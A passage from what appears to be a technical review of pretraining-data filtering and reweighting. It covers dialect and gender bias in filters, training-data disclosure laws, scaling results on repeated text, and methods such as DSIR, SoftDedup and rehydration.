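The annotators also rated 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 as reinforcing stereotypes and 28.9% as inappropriate for a model to generate. Both figures are uncertain, because the annotators barely agreed on appropriateness and agreed no more often than expected by chance on stereotypes. C4's blocklist reduced both rates but also removed a large share of the AAL text, so the retention rate alone would make the blocklist's effect look entirely bad.

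The blocklist also changed which grammatical features were common in the remaining text. Before it was applied, the AAL feature the researchers detected most often was leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running". This feature was far less common afterwards. Use of such features varies by region and class, so a filter may affect some AAL speakers more than others, which an average for the whole dialect would not show.

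### The same questions for images

Filters for image-text data raise the same measurement problems. Many developers use CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches a picture, and delete low-scoring pairs. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) repeated this step in *Who's in and who's out?* on 12.8 million pairs from a public collection, keeping the top 30%.

The pairs carry no information about the people in them, so the team used Amazon's face-analysis software to guess the gender and age of people in a sample of about 11,000 images, each with a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, meaning that a filter removes more from a group that was already underrepresented. The filter was also more likely to remove images of older women than of older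 men, and of boys than of girls.

They checked the gender result with a second method, comparing the faces with a database of people who had reported their own gender. Of 2,444 female-labelled images, 608 passed (24.9%), compared with 847 of 3,070 male-labelled ones (27.6%). The ratio is 0.90, with a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.99 by the formula from the worked example, so the gap is probably real but could be tiny. The direction is the same in both methods, but the second isn't fully independent because it uses CLIP's own representation of the faces.

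Faces labelled white made up 66.8% of the images but passed filtering less often than those labelled Latino or Black, so amplification did not hold for race. Faces labelled Asian passed least often.

Captions that mentioned lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender people also passed less often than captions with other identity terms. The team had also planned to study the words "black" and "white", but they read samples and found that most of these captions described clothes, so an automatic count would have treated a white shirt as a white person.

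Hong and colleagues caution that some groups may appear more often on websites with accurate captions, in which case even an unbiased filter would keep more of their images. Stock photo sites, for example, had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website. Comparing groups within one type of site would help separate this effect from bias in the filter.

### From deleted text to model behaviour

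*AboutMe*, *Data Caricatures* and the CLIP audit all measured data without training a model. A low retention rate for a group's text doesn't necessarily make a model worse for that group. The deleted pages may have been junk, or the model may learn the same things from other people's text. As Lucy and colleagues note, some writers may even want their text deleted because they object to companies training on their work.

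Some evidence links removing a group's text to worse model performance for that group. The image-text models that Pouget and colleagues trained only on English captions were worse at recognising landmarks and household items from around the world. The educational classifier cut the share of African American Language (AAL) in FineWeb to about a thirtieth of what it had been. Separately, the model that Penedo and colleagues trained on the filtered text became much worse at predicting African American tweets. But it also became worse at predicting white-aligned tweets, so the loss of AAL may not be the main cause.

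In the missing experiment, a developer would train one model on FineWeb-Edu plus the AAL documents that the classifier deleted, and another on FineWeb-Edu plus the same amount of deleted informal text in mainstream English. If the first model understood AAL better, the loss of AAL text in particular would be to blame for poor understanding of AAL. If the two did equally well, any informal writing would help, and the developer could loosen the filter. The developer would first need to check by hand that the documents are in AAL, because the detector is often wrong.

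*Data Caricatures* cites a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. A model's ability to understand African American Language (AAL) may therefore matter more to them than its ability to write it. A test of understanding could give the model the same medical or legal question in AAL and in mainstream English and compare the answers.

Comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data can also show that a filter has no benefit to offset what it removes. *FineVision* (2025), which describes a large collection of image-text training data, tested filtering by ratings on four quality scales. The models trained on the full dataset did best.

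### What developers disclose

Outsiders can audit these corpora because their developers released the data. For most commercial models, outsiders must rely on what companies publish, and the law requires companies to disclose little about filtering.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. It covers the data after pre-processing, so companies don't have to report how much they started with or how much they deleted. They only have to give the final size of the text as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

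One section covers the removal of illegal content, including blocklists and classifiers. But it explicitly excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", which seems to cover quality classifiers. The Commission says it wanted to protect trade secrets, including exactly how companies curate their data.

Some answers could still help an auditor. Companies must describe the languages in the data and list the largest 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. If they used only part of a large public dataset, they must say in general terms how they chose it. They need to describe regional or demographic characteristics only where the information is readily available and relevant. To calculate a retention rate, an auditor would also need the deleted text or counts of it.

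In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document for a Microsoft model. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The EU could not start enforcing the rule until August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

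Blankvoort and colleagues graded the five documents on 242 points. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss open model, did best, with 92.9% for transparency, while the Microsoft document scored 33.3%. Because the grading follows the Commission's form, a company could score well without saying what share of pages its quality classifier deleted.

California also requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI is challenging the law and in November 2026 asked a federal appeals court to block its enforcement against the company. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that disclosure laws won't make companies accountable while the practices and reasoning behind their datasets stay hidden. A company could publish the retention rates for each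 filtering step and group, as in the worked example, along with the error rate of its group labels, without revealing its training text or exact thresholds.

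## How strict to filter for a given training budget

A strict filter improves the average page but leaves fewer pages, so a long training run has to repeat them. A run of D tokens on a dataset of U distinct tokens makes D / U passes through the text, or epochs. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, so a run of 20 trillion would go through it about five times. The RefinedWeb rules alone would leave roughly 31 trillion tokens (13% of 240 trillion), and the same run wouldn't finish one pass. Which filter is better depends on how fast repeated text loses its value and how much better the strictly filtered text is on the first pass.

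### How fast repeated text loses value

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure this. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a prediction error only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass through 178 billion. People often quote four epochs as a limit, but the decline is gradual. The team fitted a formula for how many fresh tokens would be as useful as U tokens repeated R more times after the first pass:

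D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

The constant R\* was about 15. Four epochs (R = 3) are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, ten are worth 7.8, and 40 are worth 14.9. No number of epochs is worth more than 16 epochs of fresh text.

This formula alone shows why the best filter changes with the budget. Suppose a strict filter keeps a tenth as much text as a loose one. The table gives amounts of text as multiples of what the strict filter keeps. The last column shows how many times more useful a strictly filtered token must be than a loosely filtered one for the strict filter to be the better choice.

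| Training budget | Passes, strict set | Worth in fresh text | Passes, loose set | Worth in fresh text | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | Any |
| 10 | 10 | 7.8 | 1 | 10 | 1.3 times |
| 40 | 40 | 14.9 | 4 | 37.2 | 2.5 times |
| 160 | 160 | 16.0 | 16 | 104.8 | 6.6 times |

On a short training run, any improvement in quality justifies a strict filter, but on a very long run the filtered text has to be several times better to justify it. This reasoning is simplified, because it treats one good token as worth a fixed number of poorer ones.

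Muennighoff and colleagues also tested two filters on models with 4.2 billion parameters, each trained on 84 billion tokens. They kept the quarter of the text that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best and repeated it almost twice, which improved scores on 19 tasks. Removing duplicates and repeating the remainder four times didn't help. Filtering helped more on a noisier dataset, so they recommend filtering only noisy text.

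Their formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition. It implies that extra epochs eventually do nothing, but in practice they can make a model worse, because it memorises the text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore add a penalty to the predicted error. In its simplest form it is

P·R·N / U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with every repeat, and it is largest for a big model with little text. It also depends on weight decay, a setting that steadily shrinks a model's parameters during training and so discourages memorisation. Raising weight decay to ten times its standard strength cut P by about 70%.

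*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. That number was four to five for runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for runs of 300. With the text fixed at a billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. The experiments used no weight decay, so a tuned recipe would probably allow more repetition.

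Researchers disagree about whether some kinds of text can be repeated more than others. Chai and Xiong found that code can be repeated for fewer epochs than prose. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found nearly the same pattern across web pages, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best number of repeats is higher for text that models predict well. This seems to conflict with Chai and Xiong's result, since code is fairly predictable.

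### Image-text models: the best cutoff loosens as training gets longer

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) ranked 128 million image-caption pairs by how well the caption matched the picture, then trained models on the top-ranked pairs, using different cutoffs. They measured the training budget in pairs processed, counting repeats. With a budget of 32 million, the strictest selection (the top 10% to 20%) gave the best average score over 18 tasks, and the top 40% gave the worst. At 640 million, the order reversed. The top 10% is 12.8 million pairs, so training went through it 2.5 times with the smaller budget and would go through it 50 times with the larger one.

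They also compared training on the whole pool with training on only the pairs that pass the filter behind LAION, a widely used public dataset. This filter keeps about 10% of the pairs. At 128 million pairs processed, the filtered pairs beat the whole pool by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million, by which time training had used each filtered pair about 35 times, the whole pool was better.

To explain the reversal, the team split the pool into quality bands and estimated how much a model learns from each band on each pass. They assumed that a band's usefulness b halves after every τ passes, so that on pass k + 1 it is

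b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

After about four passes, the top 10% of the pool was less useful than pairs ranked between 30% and 40% were on their first pass. Goyal and colleagues could use the estimates for single bands to predict the best cutoff without training on every combination. They predicted that keeping the top 10% would give the best ImageNet accuracy for budgets of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% for budgets up to 350 million, and the top 30% for larger budgets.

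The exact turning points won't apply to language models. Image-text models learn by comparing each pair with many others, so the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the pool. Goyal and colleagues therefore expect that the reversal might come much later with a larger pool.

### Ten passes through strictly filtered text

For text, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that a strictly filtered dataset can beat a looser one even when it is repeated ten times. The paper compared the text that passes the RefinedWeb rules with DCLM-Baseline, which is roughly the top tenth of that text by classifier score. Both models in each comparison trained on the same total number of tokens, so one made ten passes through DCLM-Baseline while the other made a single pass through the larger set. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline had the better average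 on 22 tasks, at training budgets of very different sizes.

The result depended on raising the weight decay. The table shows scores for models with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline.

| Epochs | Standard weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

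Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost by training for ten epochs. Fang and colleagues suggest multiplying weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of repeats. That would mean about tripling it for ten epochs, although doubling worked better in this test.

The number of training tokens per parameter also mattered. When it was higher, the strict set could be repeated more times before a model trained on it scored no better than one trained on the looser set. A larger model trained on the same number of tokens reached that point after fewer repeats.

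Fang and colleagues' comparison corresponds to the second row of the invented table above, where strictly filtered text needs only a modest advantage to be the better choice. But when text is much scarcer than computation, they expect a couple of passes through the looser set to beat very heavy repetition of the strict one, DCLM-Baseline.

### Training on the raw crawl

Mohri and colleagues studied the other extreme, asking which dataset gives the lowest prediction error when there is no limit on model size or the number of passes. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the 240-trillion-token pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters.

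On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with the output of the five filters in the first section's table, from the English filter alone to DCLM-Baseline. They varied the length of training, tuned the weight decay, and measured the average error on three test sets: C4, FineWeb-Edu and text written by a language model. All three contain clean English text, which if anything should favour the filtered versions.

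As the computing budget rose, raw text went from the worst choice to the best. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, never did as well on raw text as on the four loosest of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on raw text than on any filtered version, and larger models reached that point sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text had the lowest error.

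DCLM-Baseline may have lost in this test because it had too little text, since 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only 14 million. Mohri and colleagues therefore gave it 100 million tokens, slightly more than the RefinedWeb version had. The raw text and the more loosely filtered versions still did better with enough training and a large enough model. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were much noisier but showed roughly the same trend.

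### Why junk does little harm to a large model

Mohri and colleagues then deliberately added two kinds of junk: strings of random letters arranged like words, and extra web pages with their words in random order. The shuffled pages contained up to eight times as much text as the original sample.

Shuffled pages and random strings both hurt the 15-million-parameter model. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with shuffled pages than without them, except in the mix with the most shuffled text, where it still hadn't caught up when training stopped. A shuffled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" near each other, so a model can learn that the two are related. Random strings contain nothing to learn, but they also did less damage to larger models.

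The advantage disappeared for the first token of a document. A model can recognise a shuffled page after a few words and adjust its predictions, but it has no preceding text when predicting the first token.

Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model has room to handle good and bad text separately, and they prove this for a very simple linear model. Suppose the data contain several tasks whose inputs are completely distinct, and the model can store only r patterns. The lowest possible error, apart from unavoidable noise, is

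σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where the σ's are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. A small model has to drop the weaker patterns, and junk competes with useful text for the space. Once r is as large as the number of patterns, the sum is zero and the junk costs nothing. Real web text doesn't divide so neatly, so this is an illustration of the mechanism and not evidence that it operates in language models.

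False statements that look like good text are a different matter, because a model can't set them apart. A second simple model describes when a filter would help. Let p be the share of relevant training text that supports the right answer, and let the filter keep a share c of that text and a share w of the text supporting wrong answers. The improvement in prediction is

−ln(p + (1 − p)·w/c)

If p is 0.9 and the filter keeps 20% of the right text and 10% of the wrong, prediction improves by 0.05. If it keeps only 5% of the right text and 10% of the wrong, prediction gets worse by 0.10. If it keeps both at the same rate, prediction stays the same. Some quality classifiers may come close to this last case, since Gururangan and colleagues found that a GPT-3-style filter gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores.

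To find out how common false text is, Mohri and colleagues used a language model to check web pages related to test questions in four subjects. For astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 pages that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. Most pages did neither. Four academic subjects are a narrow sample, and the balance could be much worse for health advice or politics.

### Projecting to all of Common Crawl

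The larger the pool, the longer a model must train before raw text outperforms filtered text. Mohri and colleagues compared raw text only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules. The table shows the approximate crossover for a model with 1 billion parameters. The last two columns are derived from their figures.

| Raw pool | Passes through the pool | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Passes if the same run used filtered text |
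|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million | 1 | 0.67 billion | 0.7 | 8 |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion | 6 | 23 |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion | 100 | 77 |

A pool 15 times as large needed about 150 times as many training tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes. For a model with 80 million parameters, the crossover disappeared on the largest pool.

The team projected these crossovers to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the pool. Both gave about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which is 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for the largest training runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

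The two projections agree on 10³⁰ operations but imply very different training runs, so their agreement is weaker support for that figure than it seems. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token. Four passes through the pool are 960 trillion tokens, so 10³⁰ operations would mean a model with about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same budget would mean about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 passes. Both runs are far outside the range of the experiments, whose largest pool was 24,000 times smaller than the real one. The figure of 10³⁰ is therefore best read only as a sign that the budget would be far beyond current ones.

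Duplicates could favour either a looser or a stricter filter. Small random samples contain few of them, but Fang and colleagues found that near-copies made up 33% of a small version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of one built from 20 times as much of the crawl. The full strict set therefore holds much less distinct text than its token count suggests, which would favour a looser filter. But the raw pool has many duplicates too, so a single pass through it already repeats many pages.

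The models were also all dense, meaning they use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. Jha and colleagues found that repeating data harms these models more. Dense models with 80 million parameters began to get worse at about eight epochs, and mixtures of experts with the same number of active parameters at about four. By 32 epochs, the mixtures had lost their usual advantage over dense models. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, prevented much of the damage. Without such a remedy, developers of mixtures of experts have more reason to loosen a filter and avoid repeating data.

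The same study partly tests Mohri and colleagues' result. Jha and colleagues mixed raw text with DCLM-Baseline in five proportions. At any given number of epochs, a higher share of filtered text gave lower error. But one pass through raw text beat 32 passes through DCLM-Baseline, which is a fair comparison because the filter discards more than 97% of the raw tokens. The researchers think an intermediate filter would probably beat both. Their test supports the claim that extremely strict filtering eventually fails, but it doesn't show that not filtering is best.

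Prediction error also doesn't capture some reasons for filtering. Mohri and colleagues didn't tune their models after pre-training, and they didn't measure toxic output, leaked personal details or dangerous knowledge. A developer could accept the whole argument against quality filters and still want to filter out toxic, private or dangerous content.

### How far the two results agree

Fang and colleagues favour a strict filter and Mohri and colleagues favour none. Their experiments differ in the amount of training relative to the text available. Computation alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Fang and colleagues' largest runs took about 2 × 10²² operations, about 30 times as many as at the crossover on the 10-billion-token pool. Fang and colleagues stopped after ten passes through the strict set, when the looser set still had no repeats. A run as long as the one in the last row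 of the crossover table would make 77 passes through the filtered text. On the smallest pool, the crossover came after the equivalent of only eight passes, but the model there had more parameters than the pool had tokens, which makes repetition unusually harmful.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) distinguishes training runs limited by computation, by data and by model size. This distinction fits the results well. A developer limited by computation can't use all the good text, so they should filter strictly. A developer limited by data gains from a looser filter. A model that is too small, like the one with 15 million parameters, can't make use of poor text however long it trains.

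Some of the remaining difference may come from how success was measured. Fang and colleagues used benchmark scores, but Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict classifiers can raise these scores even while the model gets worse at predicting text. No one has yet trained the same large models on raw, loosely filtered and strictly filtered text, each for many passes, and compared the results on both measures.

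A developer can use small training runs to estimate the best level of strictness between the extremes. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorted a deduplicated English corpus into quality bands and trained models on different mixes of them. A model with 850 million parameters that repeated the top 5% about 16 times ended with a higher error than one that repeated it about ten times, though the two did equally well early in training. The paper used 27 small runs to fit a formula that predicted the error of models with up to 7 billion parameters to within 1%.

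They then used the formula to search for the best mix for a model with 2.5 billion parameters. Half the tokens came from the top 5% of the corpus, 49% from the next 15%, and almost none from the rest. That is about ten passes through the top band and three through the next. This mix beat four others, so at this size the best filter was still quite strict, though less strict than taking only the top 5%.

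### Effects on groups and small languages

None of these studies measures whose text a looser filter would restore, or whether models would work better for those people. Goyal and colleagues describe their filters as neutral by design but don't test this. One of those filters relies on CLIP scores, and Hong and colleagues found signs of gender bias in a filter of that kind. Fang and colleagues warn that repeating data can amplify bias. Repeating a whole corpus doesn't change any group's share of it, because every document is repeated equally often, but the model trains for longer on whatever skew the filter left.

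Training on raw Common Crawl would bring back a lot of text in languages other than English, but Mohri and colleagues tested their models only on English, so they can't say how much speakers of those languages would gain.

Small languages run out of text at training budgets that are trivial for English. Muennighoff and colleagues note that a filtered web corpus for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian might hold about 100 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters would need 200 passes through such a corpus, or 2,000 if a classifier kept only a tenth of it. A cutoff that works well for English could therefore be far too strict for these languages. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that heavily repeating part of a corpus can waste much of the training computation, but they caution developers against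 deleting text from small languages or minority subjects just because it looks repetitive.

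## Weighting or rewriting text instead of deleting it

Instead of deleting a document, developers can reweight it by changing how often it is sampled during training or how much it counts. They can also repair or rewrite a poor page until it passes the filters. The methods below set the weights or finish the rewriting before training begins. The next section covers weights that change during training.

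### Undoing a filter's skew

OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2, and found that the filter had made a gender bias worse. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) gives the prompt "a ceo" as an example. A model trained on unfiltered images drew more men than women, and one trained on filtered images drew almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the raw data showed women in sexualised contexts more often and that the filter's classifiers were also biased. It had also set the filter to catch nearly all violent and sexual images. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate any rule.

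To measure the skew, OpenAI counted words in the captions. Filtering reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%.

OpenAI then trained a second classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each. Each remaining image got the weight

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts four times as much as an image with a weight of 1. OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, and a filter that removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The formula gives these weights:

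| | Share before filter | Share after filter | P(unfiltered) | Weight | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 50% | 66.7% | 0.43 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Dogs | 50% | 33.3% | 0.60 | 1.5 | 50% |

The method needs a fairly weak classifier. A perfect one would learn exactly which images the filter removes and give every surviving image the same weight, so the reweighting would change nothing. If the filter keeps a share k of the data, each surviving image is 1/k times as common in the filtered set as in the unfiltered one, so its weight would be k. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could recognise broad categories of image but not the filter's exact boundary.

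After weighting, "woman" was 1% less frequent than in the unfiltered captions and "man" was 1% more frequent. (OpenAI's sentence names the two words in the opposite order, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* also matches the figures to the words this way.) A model trained further with the weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased prompts that OpenAI had found earlier. OpenAI therefore did measure this remedy's effect on a social group, though it calls the word counts a proxy. The method is meant only to restore the balance of the unfiltered data, which already favoured men for "a ceo".

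Weighting also can't restore text that the filter deleted. C4's blocklist kept 58% of the pages labelled as African American Language (AAL) and 93.8% of the white-aligned ones, so a weight of about 1.6 on the remaining AAL pages would restore the original ratio. But all the extra weight would go to AAL pages that contain no blocklisted words. The FineWeb-Edu classifier kept AAL-labelled documents at about a thirtieth of the usual rate, so restoring their share would require a weight of about 30. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, training on the same text 30 times is worth about as much as training once on 14 times as much fresh text.

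For the next version of the image generator, OpenAI loosened the filter itself. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes relaxing the broad filters for sex and violence and adding narrower ones for material such as graphic sexual images. OpenAI reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures for the change. In early tests, the people DALL·E 3 drew were mostly white, young and female, so OpenAI had ChatGPT add more varied descriptions to users' prompts.

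### Importance resampling

The same kind of ratio can make web text resemble a chosen reference set. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, call their version DSIR. It has three steps:

1. Count the words and two-word sequences in the reference set and in the raw text, using a hash function to sort them into 10,000 buckets.
2. Give each raw document the weight w = p_ref(z) / p_raw(z), where z is the document's count for each bucket and the two probabilities come from the counts in step 1.
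3. Draw documents at random, without replacement, with chances proportional to their weights.

The weight estimates the ratio r from the section on quality classifiers, but text is drawn at random in proportion to the weight instead of being selected by a cutoff. In that section's invented example, worked science solutions made up 1% of the web and had a ratio of 10, so they make up 10% of the resampled text. Everyday questions and answers go from 30% to 60%, and everything else from 69% to 30%. These proportions match the reference set's, which a cutoff fails to do. The match holds only if the sample is no larger than 10% of the web, because worked solutions are 1% of the web and can't fill a tenth of a larger sample.

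Xie and colleagues used Wikipedia and books as the reference set and selected text from the Pile, a large mixed corpus. They trained small models on each selection and tested them on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| How they selected the text | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|
| At random | 80.3 |
| GPT-3-style classifier with a random cutoff | 79.9 |
| The same classifier, keeping the top scores | 81.5 |
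| DSIR | 82.3 |

DSIR beat the GPT-3 method by about 2.5 points, but it beat a plain cutoff by less than one point. The Pile's builders had already filtered its web text with a similar classifier, which may explain why the GPT-3 method did no better than selecting text at random.

If resampling works perfectly, each group gets the share it has in the reference set, whatever its share of the web. A dialect that makes up 0.1% of the web and 0.001% of Wikipedia and books would make up 0.001% of the resampled data. Resampling therefore corrects the distortion that a cutoff adds, but reproduces the reference set's bias more faithfully. In samples, DSIR's selection looked more formal than the classifier's. OpenAI's correction avoids the reference set's bias because its target is the unfiltered data.

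Xie and colleagues acknowledge that DSIR could amplify biases in the reference set. They also suggest using it to collect more text from underrepresented groups, which would require a good reference set for each group. Their main experiments show how much the reference set matters, though they don't measure the effect on any social group. The researchers selected text for eight specialised tasks and then tried each selection on the other tasks. With the worst selection for each task, scores fell by 6% on average, and by 30% on a test of recognising extremely partisan news.

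A document's weight also depends on its length, because the weight is a product with one factor for each word or two-word sequence. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) notes that the factors' logarithms are negative on average in ordinary source text. If the average is −0.01, a document with 100 factors has a weight of e⁻¹, or 0.37, and one with 1,000 has a weight of e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005. DSIR therefore favours short documents, while nearly every filter that Lucy and colleagues tested favoured long ones. Averaging the logarithms instead of adding them reduces the problem.

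### Sampling common text less often

Deduplication treats two pages just above a similarity threshold as copies and two pages just below it as entirely different. He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, replace the threshold with a sliding scale. They keep every document but sample common text less often. To measure how common a document is, they train a simple model on the corpus that predicts each token from the three before it. For a document of N tokens, commonness is the geometric mean of the predicted probabilities:

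p(x) = (P₁ · P₂ · … · P_N)^(1/N)

Taking the N-th root stops long documents from looking rare merely because they are long. He and colleagues then rank the documents by commonness, split them into equal groups, and give group k the sampling weight

W_k = C · (1 / p_k)^T

Here p_k is the commonness at the group's boundary, C makes the weights add up to 1, and T sets how strongly the method reduces the weight of common text. If T is 1 and three groups have a commonness of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02, their weights are in the ratio 1 to 4 to 10. The main test used 20 groups and a tenfold difference between the highest and lowest weights.

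He et al. trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens of lightly deduplicated web text. The average score on 12 tasks was 36.8 with ordinary sampling and 38.6 with SoftDedup. A model trained on a MinHash-deduplicated version scored 37.4, but that version had also undergone extra cleaning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deduplication. On two corpora that had already been strictly deduplicated, models trained with SoftDedup reached the same perplexity as with ordinary sampling in 26% to 39% fewer steps. Calculating the weights took seven hours on four CPU cores, while training took at least 930 GPU hours.

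The name is slightly misleading, because the method measures how predictable the wording is and doesn't count copies. A unique page written in everyday phrases gets a low weight and a page of gibberish gets a high one, so a developer should remove gibberish before weighting. Text in a minority dialect would probably gain weight, since a model trained on the whole corpus predicts it poorly. He et al. didn't test this or measure the effect on any other social group.

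SoftDedup reports results for 22 kinds of text. On the lightly deduplicated corpus, the method improved perplexity for 18 of them but slightly worsened it for American court opinions, from 9.86 to 10.13. Legal writing has many stock phrases, so a loss there would make sense. But on one of the strictly deduplicated corpora, perplexity on court opinions improved from 13.36 to 12.93, so the method doesn't consistently harm legal text.

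### Repeating pages that had copies

Penedo and colleagues deduplicated FineWeb2 globally, a method that had disappointed them on the English FineWeb, and then deliberately repeated some pages, which they call rehydration. This relies on the pattern described in the section on duplicates. Their cleaning rules rejected above-average shares of both the pages with no copies and the pages with the most, so a graph of rejection rate against cluster size (the number of near-copies found for a page) is U-shaped.

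Penedo and colleagues used the rejection rate as a cheap measure of quality. The cluster size with the lowest rate gets a weight of 10, so training uses each of its pages ten times. Every cluster size with a rate above the overall average gets a weight of 1. The rest fall in between. If f is the rejection rate for a cluster size, g the overall rate and f_min the lowest rate, a straight line between the two ends gives

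weight = 1 + 9 · (g − f) / (g − f_min)

Here is an invented corpus of 1,000 deduplicated pages, 500 of which the rules reject. The last two columns assume all pages are equally long.

| Cluster size | Pages | Rejected | Pages kept | Weight | Share of kept text | Share after rehydration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 56% | 308 | 1 | 61.6% | 16.4% |
| 2 to 5 | 200 | 35% | 130 | 7.75 | 26.0% | 53.5% |
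| 6 to 50 | 80 | 30% | 56 | 10 | 11.2% | 29.8% |
| Over 50 | 20 | 70% | 6 | 1 | 1.2% | 0.3% |

For clusters of 2 to 5 pages, the weight is 1 + 9 × (50 − 35) / (50 − 30) = 7.75.

Rehydration generally improved benchmark scores, even in languages where deduplication had helped little. Penedo and colleagues also trained separate models on pages from clusters of different sizes, and the models' results closely matched the clusters' rejection rates.

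Penedo and colleagues contrast their method with weights that Tang and colleagues chose by hand in 2024, which repeat a page 3 times if it had 2 to 5 copies, 5 times for up to 100 copies, 8 times for up to 1,000, and 10 times beyond that. This gives the highest weights to the most-copied pages, which Penedo and colleagues found to be generally worse. Fixed thresholds also don't carry over well from one language to another, because clusters of duplicates are smaller in a smaller corpus.

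Setting weights by rejection rate carries any bias in the cleaning rules into the weights. Rehydration also reduces the share of pages that nobody copies. In the invented corpus, training uses each page 3.8 times on average, so a small group whose pages all appear only once would drop to about a quarter of its previous share. People who write on little-visited personal sites might be such a group. Penedo and colleagues did not measure this effect, and they acknowledge that their benchmarks don't cover bias or diversity.

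Vinagre and colleagues added a version of rehydration to their European Portuguese corpus in September 2026. Their weights rise with cluster size but stop rising for very large clusters, so they are closer to the hand-set scheme than to FineWeb2's. They store the weights alongside the documents so developers can choose whether to use them, but they haven't tested them in training. The Portuguese web archive they used crawls some news sites daily and the general web only quarterly, so a large cluster may partly reflect how often the archive visited a site. The weights could then increase the corpus's already large share of news. Vinagre and colleagues estimate that about 15% of the final corpus is Brazilian Portuguese, but they don't report whether the weights would change that share.

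### Grading quality instead of using a cutoff

A classifier's scores can also set how often training repeats a document. *Olmo 3* calls this quality-aware upsampling and uses a curve, rather than a cutoff, to give higher-scoring documents more repeats. In one example, training skips the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and uses the top 5% seven times, with the rest in between. The developers chose seven as the maximum after experiments.

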